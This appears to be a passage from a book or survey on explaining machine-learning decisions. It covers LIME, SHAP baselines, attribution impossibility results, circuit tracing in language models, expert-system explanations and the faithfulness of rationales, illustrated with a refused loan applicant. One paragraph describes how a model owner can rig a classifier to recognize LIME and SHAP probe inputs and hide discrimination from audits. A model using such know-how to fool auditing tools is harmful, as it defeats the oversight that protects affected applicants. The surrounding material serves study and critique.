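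Ribeiro and colleagues admit two limits. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. And if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear model. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the classifier on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

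### Dividing the output among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point. Game theorists have a standard way of dividing a payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else has already joined, called the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the features as players and the output as the payoff. Feature *i* receives

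$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest are set to a baseline. The fraction is the proportion of feature orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So the formula gives the average change in output from switching *i* to its actual value, taken over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time.

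Take A's score, with zeros as the baseline. If the analyst fills in the postcode flag first, the score rises by 0.232, from 0.100 to 0.332. If she fills it in last, the score rises by 0.336, from 0.450 to 0.786. It rises by 0.327 if only the missed payment comes before the flag and by 0.354 if only the debt does. With three features there are six orders. The flag comes first in two of them and last in two, so its Shapley value is

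$$\frac{2(0.232) + 2(0.336) + 0.327 + 0.354}{6} = 0.303.$$

The order in which features are added affects their contributions to the probability because the logistic function is nonlinear. It doesn't affect their contributions to the sum *z* (the logit), because each feature changes *z* by the same amount in any order. If the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value for *z* is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline.

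Suppose applicants average 0.5 missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.3, and one in five lives in a marked postcode. The table gives A's attributions under several choices an analyst could defend. The third row uses A's neighbour, who has the same flag but no debt or missed payments.

| What the analyst explains | Baseline | Missed payment | Debt | Postcode flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Zeros | 0.8 (23%) | 1.2 (34%) | 1.5 (43%) |
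| Logit | Population means | 0.4 (21%) | 0.3 (16%) | 1.2 (63%) |
| Logit | The neighbour | 0.8 (40%) | 1.2 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| Score | Zeros | 0.150 (22%) | 0.234 (34%) | 0.303 (44%) |
| Refusal (1) or approval (0) | Zeros | 0.167 (17%) | 0.167 (17%) | 0.667 (67%) |

Changing the baseline from zeros to population means raises the postcode flag's share from 43 to 63 per cent, even though the model is the same. Most applicants have some debt, so A's debt is only slightly unusual, but most don't live in a marked postcode. Her debt and her missed payment also swap places in the ranking. With the neighbour as the baseline, the flag's share falls to zero, and the bank could print that row to support the letter it sent her. The baseline is a software setting that plays the same role as van Fraassen's contrast.

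Lundberg and Lee prove that their division is the only one with three properties, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works through the argument in detail. The attributions must add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature must get zero (missingness), and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall (consistency). The theorem takes as given a way of representing absent features, and all three logit rows satisfy the theorem, so it does not prove that SHAP gives the correct shares.

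Lundberg and Lee themselves average over the population. The starting point for A then has to be the average logit, −0.6, and her contributions of 0.4, 0.3 and 1.2 bring it to 1.3. (Their formula for linear models gives the starting point as the intercept, −2.2, from which the same contributions reach only −0.3.) Strictly, they average over people who share the features already filled in, so a feature that the model ignores can still get credit. Suppose that A's file holds a second code that always equals the flag and that the formula ignores. Knowing either one determines the other, so the two split the flag's credit and get 0.6 each. An analyst who treats the features as independent gives the ignored code zero, which is right about what produced the score. Splitting the credit is the same mistake as citing race to explain a model that has no race input, which Zerilli was willing to tolerate.

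### Shares and changes

In the opening example, A's table of changes and her table of attributions show different things. An attribution divides up the difference between her output and a baseline, while an intervention shows the new output after something is changed. The bank would still refuse her if she paid off her debt, even though the debt has a 34 per cent share of the logit in the first row.

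Attributions have the advantage that they can still list the factors when no single change reverses a decision. This was true of the refusal of C, the applicant with the higher debt. With zeros as the baseline, her three factors have attributions of 0.8, 2.4 and 1.5.

An analyst can also search for a useful intervention automatically. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give a formula for this from earlier work by Wachter and others:

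$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(c) - T\bigr)^2 + d(c, x),$$

where *c* is a changed application, *T* the target output and *d* the distance between *c* and the real application *x*. Raising λ forces the changed application to reach the target, and the last term keeps the change small. The analyst has to decide how far apart two postcodes are compared with two levels of debt, so this method has an arbitrary setting of its own. But the answer is a definite application, and anyone who can run the model can confirm that the bank would approve it.

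People often use attributions to predict what a change would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that these predictions can be badly wrong. It cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the results. Its theorem covers any method that is *complete*, meaning that attributions add up to the output minus the average output at the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

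Suppose two models estimate an applicant's risk from debt ratio alone, and both give 0.2 for no debt and 0.5 for a ratio of 0.4. With zero debt as the baseline, completeness requires that a ratio of 0.4 get an attribution of 0.3 in both models, because that is the difference between the two estimates. In the first model, the estimate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.5. In the second, it rises to 0.7 at a ratio of 0.3, then falls to 0.5 at 0.4. Despite the equal attributions, an applicant with a ratio of 0.4 who pays off a little debt would lower their estimated risk in the first model and raise it in the second.

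Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the case that a user might want to tell apart, as long as the class of models is rich enough to bend in this way, which neural networks are. They treat the user as running a statistical test on the attribution, and show that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If she catches 80 per cent of the models in which paying off debt backfires, she must also raise a false alarm for at least 80 per cent of those in which it helps, which is no better than guessing. These are worst-case rates over all the models in the class, and the theorem does not apply to linear models such as the bank's logit.

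Trained models may not resemble the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well attributions showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain slope, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance. They recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs, as the analyst did for A.

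*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that even for very simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make it impossible to attribute the output correctly to individual features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. A lender, for example, might report one figure for everything connected with an address.

### When the methods disagree

An analyst who ranks the features in the bank's logit by coefficient puts debt first, at 3.0. If she instead multiplies each coefficient by A's value for that feature, she gets 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, which puts the postcode first. Both are standard attribution methods, and both describe the formula correctly.

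Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One described a refused loan where two explanations disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

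The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants, each with a high or low risk label from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same positions. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

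Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model, but some of it arises because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, the plain slope agreed with SmoothGrad, and slope times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so the bank's formula splits them in exactly the same way if the baseline is zero. This kind of disagreement doesn't mean that either method is broken, because "the most important feature" doesn't specify whether to compare slopes or contributions. Practitioners seem to have no settled way of choosing. When the researchers showed them conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

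### A model of the model

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to calling these outputs explanations. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one, much as Newton's laws approximate relativity. Engineers can rely on Newton's laws because they know where the approximation fails. A rejected applicant who receives a short list of weights doesn't know how different a case can be from hers before the weights stop applying, and the list may mislead her badly. The weights also depend on a comparison she can't see. To measure the importance of someone's salary, LIME has to compare it with another salary, and nobody has shown which one is correct. In a photograph, comparing each pixel with grey makes grey pixels appear to have no effect.

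A critic could go further and call LIME and SHAP rationalizations. LIME's linear model is built by a separate program after the classifier has produced its output, so it played no part in producing that output, and it is kept short to suit a reader. The model agrees with the classifier on a chosen set of cases, and somebody can pick the settings that give the most respectable answer. If a person explained her conduct this way, we would say she was making up reasons after the fact. Mittelstadt and his co-authors warn that explanations can offer "seemingly rational bases for otherwise unjustifiable decisions" and discourage people from contesting them.

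The best reply is that an explanation given after the event can still be true. A rationalization is flawed because the person giving it would do so whatever their real reasons were. The analyst can test the claim that the postcode drove A's score without relying on LIME, by clearing the postcode flag, rerunning the model and seeing whether the score changes. Until she has checked an attribution this way, it is a hypothesis about the model, even though it looks like a measurement.

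This reply is sound, but it depends heavily on how the analyst runs the test. Krishna and colleagues note that other researchers have built attacks on LIME and SHAP. Both tools feed the classifier artificial cases, and a dishonest owner can add code that recognizes these cases and treats them fairly while applying the discriminatory model to real applicants. The test therefore has to use applications that could pass for real ones. The test also can't show how the classifier gets from input to output. A network might penalize the postcode directly, or it might first work out the applicant's likely ethnicity and penalize that. If the two networks gave the same scores for every application, no outside test could distinguish them.

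### Switching off parts and swapping them

To find the route, researchers intervene on the model's internal components. The simplest method is *ablation*. They run the network but replace one component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the final output changes, the component contributed to it. Choosing between zero and an average raises the baseline problem again. Ablating a component may also have little effect because backup components take over its work, just as no single change mattered for C.

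*Activation patching* uses a value from another run instead of an artificial one. Most of this research is on language models, which are classifiers of a sort because they score every possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far. A researcher follows four steps to find where a model stores the country in "The capital of France is".

1. She runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and records the activity of every component.
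2. She runs it on the French prompt and notes how far the score for "Rome" falls below the score for "Paris".
3. She runs the French prompt again, but overwrites one component's activity with the recording from the Italian run.
4. She measures how much of the gap between the two original runs this closes.

If Δ is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", the last step computes

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{French}}}{\Delta_{\text{Italian}} - \Delta_{\text{French}}}.$$

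A value near 1 means that this component alone carries almost everything that distinguishes the two countries for this output, and a value near 0 means that swapping it makes almost no difference. She can also test individual links by patching only what one component passes to one later component. The links that survive this testing form a circuit, which *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) defines as a sparse part of the network's computation that captures a specific aspect of its behaviour. Testing every link separately is slow, so their method treats the search as one optimization problem and prunes many links at once.

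### Tracing one answer

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. Single neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for replacing the neurons with units that are easier to label. The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and then a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each position. The method has five steps.

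1. Researchers train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the output of every MLP. They gave the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku up to 30 million units, and a penalty during training keeps all but a small number inactive at any moment. Each unit reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one.
2. They choose a prompt, freeze the attention patterns at the values they had on it, and add an error term wherever the transcoder missed something. The resulting *local replacement model* matches the original's output on that prompt exactly.
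3. They compute the strength of each link by multiplying the activity of the sending unit by the weight of its connection to the receiving one. Freezing has made these effects linear, so they add up, just as the contributions of A's features add up in the logit.
4. They prune the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. They label the units that remain, group similar ones, and test the graph by perturbing units and checking whether later units and the output change as it predicts.

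In one of their examples, a small 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Units for each word activate units that promote its first letter in the right position, so "Digital" leads to D in first place and "Analytics" to A in second. These feed into units labelled "say DAG", which raise the score of the final token. Units for being inside an acronym and for the N already in the prompt also raise that score.

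The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and his co-authors suspect that it works mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method holds these attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain them. The graph can show that information moved from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this question with a method that identifies the signals that cause a head to attend to one token rather than another.

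### How much the graphs account for

The local replacement model matches the original perfectly only because its error terms contain whatever the transcoder failed to capture. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the prompt the researchers used to build the replacement. A harder test is to remove the error terms and the freezing, and replace the MLPs with the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that the most likely next token then matched the 18-layer model's on about half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those on which the model was very confident. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still gives a figure of about 50 per cent.

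Researchers also score the graphs themselves. The *completeness score* is the fraction of the influence entering each node that comes from somewhere other than an error term, averaged over the nodes that matter most. The *replacement score* is the fraction of influence from prompt to output that travels along paths with no error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.90 and 0.62 for its best design, averaged over 100 prompts. The replacement score is much lower because the influence lost to error terms adds up over the steps of a path. If a tenth of the influence at every step came from error terms, only 59 per cent would get through five steps without meeting one. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.95 and 0.8, but for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which are far smaller than the models people use in 2026.

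A high replacement score can overstate how well the method works. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of how well the transcoder imitates individual MLPs, which is different from how well the whole substitute behaves like the original. On the second test, transcoders did substantially worse than a simplified version of the model's own neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem with circuits from a related technique: removing the error terms severely disrupts the model, so the labelled part can't reproduce the model's behaviour by itself. In the perturbation tests on Anthropic's graphs, the results generally agreed with the graphs in direction, with some deviations. This is decent evidence that the acronym circuit is real, but much weaker evidence that a graph lists everything that mattered, which a refused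 applicant would need to know.

Even if better transcoders shrink the error terms and somebody explains the attention patterns, Dhurandhar's point that a full causal graph may be unreadable would still apply. After pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which Ameisen and colleagues call "too much information to interpret all at once". The acronym circuit has three neat paths because people grouped the units and named the groups. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, human experts likewise derived the final circuit from the computed graph. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations are made, treats what such programs extract as candidate evidence that an analyst still has to interpret and then present to somebody else. Even the label "say DAG" is a short description written for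 a reader, who has to take it on trust if they see only the finished diagram.

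## Writing an account a person can follow

Once an analyst has a list or diagram of a decision's drivers, someone still has to write the sentences the applicant will read. Programmers have been automating this work since the early 1970s. Their methods differ most in how the text depends on the decision procedure. Some produce text that changes whenever the procedure changes, while others could produce the same text for a decision reached in a completely different way.

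### Printing the rules

The first programs that explained their results were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from specialists. The crudest method was canned text, in which programmers guessed what users would ask and stored the answers in advance. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, give a 1972 program for disorders of the body's salts and acids as an early example. Such text matches the decision only if programmers keep it up to date, because, as Swartout (1981) points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, anyone can change the code without changing the text. If the bank writes to applicants in stock sentences about debt and missed payments, and later adds a postcode flag to its model, its letters will still mention only debt and missed payments until someone rewrites them.

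MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, had a much tighter connection. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by looking up the rules that could achieve it and asking the doctor about their conditions. The doctor could type WHY in reply to a question, or HOW after a conclusion. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes both commands as ways of moving through a stored trace of the rules. WHY moved up from the question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from the conclusion to the rules that had established it. In Lacave and Diez's example, MYCIN asks for an organism's morphology (its shape), the doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints a rule that uses the morphology to infer the organism's category.

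These answers are translations of the rules the program used, so they can't differ from the code. But a faithful printout can be very hard to read. Swartout worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that calculated doses of a heart drug. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, it printed that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were bookkeeping. The doctor needed to know that the patient would get a smaller dose, but the printout contained no direct statement of this.

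Printed rules also leave out the reasons for having them. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under seven. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching, found that students couldn't learn much from rules like this one. The rule doesn't mention that tetracycline discolours young children's teeth, and it is baffling to anyone who doesn't know that. MYCIN gave the right advice without the reason. Swartout compares this to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

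### Recording why the rules are there

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try the advisor and ask him questions while they used it. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. The advisor had made the adjustment but couldn't have given that answer, because its programmers had used that fact when they wrote the code but hadn't put it in the program.

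His remedy was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the advisor and recorded the reasons for each part. It handles the patient's calcium level roughly as follows.

1. A person enters facts about the heart, including the fact that digitalis, high calcium and low potassium each make it more likely that the wrong part of the heart will set the beat.
2. A person also enters general principles, each with a goal, a rationale that fixes when the principle applies, and a method. Here the goal is to avoid poisoning the patient. The rationale covers any condition that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, and the method is to reduce the dose for patients who have one.
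3. An automatic programmer searches the facts for conditions that fit the rationale, finds calcium and potassium, and writes code to check for each.
4. It saves the links between the goals, principles, facts and code. When a doctor asks about a step, another program turns the relevant links into English.

XPLAIN can therefore show a doctor that it is lowering the dose because high calcium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect. This is a good medical reason, and it is also the reason the code contains that step. By contrast, a physician had no record of whether side effects had influenced the throat-infection classifier's threshold.

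The drawback is that people must write down the principles before the program exists. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, adds that the resulting explanations seem to suit the engineers who build such systems best. A classifier trained on data has no such principles. If the bank fitted its postcode weight of 1.5 to old lending records, nobody chose that number for a reason a program could have saved.

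### The decision and the world

Southwick imagines a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter in a dead engine. It could explain this diagnosis in three ways. It could report that the driver mentioned spluttering and that one of its rules links spluttering to a clogged filter. It could describe its strategy, which was to check the fuel system before the engine's other two subsystems because the symptoms suggested a fuel problem. Or it could explain that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

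The rule and the strategy are *decision explanations*, which describe the steps behind the program's answer. The account of the petrol is a *world explanation*, which describes how something outside the program works. Wick takes these terms from a 1989 paper by Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson.

A driver would probably like the world explanation best, though it contains no information about the program and would be just as true if the program had picked the filter at random. The report about the spluttering could be accurate even if spluttering had nothing to do with filters. Questions about A's score differ from questions about A's own prospects in the same way. A doctor can also learn something about the program from XPLAIN's world explanations, but only because XPLAIN records which facts about the heart went into which piece of code.

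### Rebuilding the argument

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, dropped the assumption that an account should follow the program's own steps. They thought existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited maintenance engineers far better than users. In their approach, the expert system follows a *line of reasoning* to a conclusion. A second problem solver then works out how to present that conclusion, building a *line of explanation* by looking for plausible connections between elements of the reasoning.

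Lacave and Diez describe how a prototype called REX produced explanations. The expert system sends clues about its reasoning to a filter, which selects the ones to pass on. The explainer then searches its own knowledge base for concepts that justify these clues, and a final module puts the result into English.

One of their examples is a concrete dam under too much load. The clues are broken pipes in the foundation, slow drainage, high water pressure under the dam, and the dam's movement downstream. The conclusion is that water is washing away the soil beneath the dam. The explainer finds a causal chain that connects them: the erosion breaks the pipes, the broken pipes slow the drainage, the trapped water pushes upwards, and the dam slides. The finished text is in the first person, as if its author had reached the conclusion by studying these causes.

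An engineer could easily follow this explanation, and it may well be right about the dam. But only the observations and the conclusion have to come from the expert system. The explainer can supply the links between them, so the expert system might have reached its conclusion quite differently, for instance by matching the symptoms against a stored list. In that case, the text would be a world explanation worded as a decision explanation.

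Wick defends reconstruction by pointing out that human experts do it too. Citing the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, he notes that experts don't remember many details of how they solved a problem. When someone asks, they rebuild an account from what they do remember and other knowledge, such as textbook material. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good.

This is a fair argument that reconstruction makes for clear writing, but it doesn't show that reconstructed accounts are accurate. If experts fill the gaps in their memory from textbooks, we should trust them less about how they reached their conclusions, however well they explain the subject. A program doesn't need to fill gaps this way, since it can store its whole trace. Wick goes further than filling gaps and suggests that the explainer could substitute a more understandable strategy if the real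 one is too complicated for a user.

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a tool that explains plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe without using the planner's trace. Instead, it searches a knowledge base for arguments that bear on the plan. For example, the entry that limits the cutting speed for rough cast iron has a note giving high tool wear as the reason. Kühn and Birk accept that only a trace can show an engineer how the system derived a plan, but they think most other users want to know why the plan is adequate.

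RIETO can justify a plan whether the system, an expert or the user drew it up. This makes it useful as an independent check, since failing to find an argument for a plan would be a warning. But because the justification would be the same whoever made the plan, it can't be a report of how the plan was made. Kühn and Birk ask whether a merely reconstructive explanation deceives the user. It surely does if its wording suggests such a report. The explanation "This speed is suitable because a higher one would wear out the tool" makes no claim about the planner, and an experienced machinist can dispute it.

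Southwick would approve of that last feature, because he judges an explanation by whether the user can act on the conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations make people happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. The bank's letter to A might do this.

### Passing on only the chosen words

A neural network has no rules to print. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, found another way to tie the text to the output, which was to make the prediction depend on the rationale. They used two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of the words, and a predictor sees only those words and produces the output. The researchers trained the pair together to minimize

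$$\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{sel}(x)}\Bigl[\,\bigl(\mathrm{pred}(z,x) - y\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|\,\Bigr].$$

Here *x* is a text and *y* its correct score. The selector sets *z*<sub>t</sub> to 1 if it passes on word *t* and to 0 if it doesn't. It chooses at random, with probabilities it learns without anyone marking which words matter, so the formula averages over its choices. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second adds λ₁ for every word passed on, and the third adds λ₂ each time the selection starts or stops, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

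They tested the method on beer reviews in which drinkers had rated the appearance, smell and feel of each beer separately. For appearance, the selector passed on about 14 per cent of the text. About 96 per cent of the chosen words were in passages that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81 per cent for a method based on attention weights.

Such a rationale can be unfaithful even though the predictor sees nothing else. Suppose the task is only to say whether a beer looks good or bad, and a review reads "It pours a murky brown with no head, and the label is nice." The selector reads the whole review, classifies the beer's appearance as bad, and passes on only the word "the". If it had classified the appearance as good, it would have passed on "and the". The predictor has learned that one word means bad and two mean good.

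This pair predicts as accurately as one that selects the actual reasons, and it scores better on the objective. The penalty for passing on "the" is λ₁ + 2λ₂, compared with 5λ₁ + 2λ₂ for "murky brown with no head". The selected text does cause the output, and it passes Woodward's test because adding a second word to it changes the verdict from bad to good. But it doesn't explain why the beer got a bad verdict, because the reasons stayed in the selector, which nobody has explained.

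The code would be harder to catch if the selector passed "murky" to the predictor, because the word looks like a good reason even if the predictor still only counts the words.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, proposed a remedy for selections that carry a verdict without the evidence for it. They added a third network, trained to make the same prediction from the words that the selector left out. If it does nearly as well as the predictor, training penalizes the selector. A selector that picked only "the" would be penalized, because the remaining words still describe the murky brown beer. This forces the selector to pass on the evidence, but the predictor may still not use it, because a selector can include every relevant phrase and still signal its verdict by the number of words.

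There is some experimental evidence for this worry. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2021) trained a classifier that saw which positions in a text a selector had chosen but none of the words. It predicted the label better than chance on several datasets.

### Learning from what people wrote

Even a faithful selection of words leaves the reader to work out how "murky brown" supports the classifier's decision. In the late 2010s, several groups trained networks to write explanations in whole sentences by imitating ones written by people.

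In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) recorded people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They trained a network to translate the state of the game and the player's move into similar remarks, then attached it to a program that had learned to play the game. The network received the board and the move, but no information about how the program had compared its options. Ehsan and colleagues were open about this, and define rationalization as explaining a program's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way.

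In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected human explanations for a standard dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one design, a network chose the label and then wrote an explanation to go with it. In another, a network wrote the explanation first, and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone.

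Writing the explanation first resembles Lei and his co-authors' design, but uses sentences instead of extracted words, and it has the same loophole. Given only the human explanations, a classifier picked the right label 97 per cent of the time. People tend to use one phrasing for a contradiction ("cannot be both") and another when nothing follows ("does not imply"). A network could therefore encode a label in its phrasing and fill the rest with nonsense. The researchers checked explanations for 100 test pairs that each network had labelled correctly. In the best explanation-first design, only about 64 per cent were correct, so the second network often reached the right label from a bad explanation. The label-first network did worse, at about 35 per cent.

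In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguished *introspection* explanations, which show how a model arrived at its output, from *justification* explanations, which show how the visible evidence fits the output. Their network produced the second kind. Given a photograph of a bird and the predicted species, it wrote a sentence about the bird's neck, beak or eyes. Training rewarded sentences that would let a reader tell that species from others.

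A sentence can earn this reward by mentioning a red eye, which identifies the species well, even if the eye isn't visible in the photograph. In 2018 Hendricks and others added a step that checks each phrase against the image. That makes the sentence more likely to be true of the bird, but the classifier might still have relied on the water behind it.

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that combines a written justification with a heat map of the evidence in a picture. Asked whether a meal is healthy, the system might answer no, highlight a hot dog, and write that it has a lot of toppings. The system computes the map after it has chosen the answer, as part of writing the sentence. The map therefore shows which parts of the picture went into the justification, and the answer may have depended on other parts.

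General-purpose language models have largely replaced these specially trained models. A developer can now prompt for a fluent explanation, about a picture or a text, without needing thousands of human explanations to train on. A language model that makes the prediction itself can write a chain of thought beforehand or a self-explanation afterwards. It can also write explanations for another classifier's predictions.

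### Turning scores into prose

In 2017 Biran and McKeown had to design their own program to turn the measured effects of features into a narrative. A developer can now give a language model a table of LIME or SHAP scores and ask for a paragraph. Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*. It classifies documents as sensitive or non-sensitive, so that an organization knows which to protect. They tested it on 16,000 American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published, after removing the markings that would have shown which were sensitive.

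The system chooses a label first and explains it afterwards. It collects evidence from a keyword search, from LIME and from SHAP. Then it passes this evidence, the label and the document to Phi-3-mini, a small language model, which writes a justification of the label in plain language. LIME and SHAP need hundreds of classifier runs per document, so Zainab and colleagues demonstrated how the system collects evidence on only ten documents.

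Zainab and colleagues had a good reason to choose LIME and SHAP. The classifier runs the same network once on the beginning of a document and once on the end, and standard gradient-based tools would have mixed up the two runs. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem because they only compare inputs with outputs. The LIME and SHAP scores are the only part of the process that ties the text to the classifier's behaviour. Keywords can show that a document mentions a delicate subject even if that subject didn't affect the classifier's decision. Phi-3-mini receives the whole document, so it can give reasons that the classifier didn't use. Zainab and colleagues describe it as only organizing and verbalizing the evidence, but they didn't measure whether it did only that.

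Phi-3-mini also has to produce a justification for whatever label it receives. In one run the full system mislabelled 1,395 of the 16,000 cables. If asked about any of these, Phi-3-mini would have to justify the wrong label, and a long diplomatic cable probably contains something that could support either one. It receives no record of disagreements within the system. Two components disagreed on 289 documents, and a separate step had to resolve the disagreement. A human reviewer would want to know which documents these were.

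Zainab and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated the text's fidelity to the classifier or its usefulness to reviewers, and they advise treating it as a diagnostic aid "rather than a causal account of the model's decisions". That is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with their abstract. The abstract presents the explanations as support for "auditable deployment", and an auditor needs to know what produced the label.

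Other researchers have begun to measure how accurately language models narrate such scores. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, use a second language model to extract the features a narrative mentions, along with their order of importance, direction and values. They then compare these with the original SHAP table. Zytek, Pidò and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, have a language model grade narratives for accuracy, completeness and style. Their narratives scored well, especially when the prompt included a few good examples, but the grading model can make mistakes too.

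With zeros as the baseline, the postcode flag has the largest share of A's logit, ahead of the debt. A narrator describing these attributions could put the debt first, leave out the flag, or write that her address had helped her. It could also add that her debt "suggests difficulty managing money", which may sound reasonable but is not in the table. Comparing the narrator's paragraph with the table would reveal all four errors.

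Such a comparison cannot reveal a fault in the table itself. If the bank chose A's neighbour as the baseline, the flag's share would fall to zero, and a language model could describe the table accurately but still write A the same letter she has already received.

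## Faithful and plausible rationales, and how each is tested

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the *plausibility* of an explanation as how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A loan officer would find the bank's letter to A plausible, but an analyst who reran the formula would find that the letter is not faithful, because it leaves out the factor that tipped the decision.

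They worry that readers will mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also calls faithfulness critical when language models inform high-stakes decisions, and urges researchers to find out how much faithfulness each application needs.

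### Why agreement with people proves little

Researchers usually test plausibility by comparing a rationale with what people would have cited. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets of texts in which people marked the passages that support each label. One of its measures divides the number of words that both the person and the model chose by the number that either chose. If a person marks ten words and a model cites eight, including seven of the person's ten, the score is 7/11, or 0.64. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

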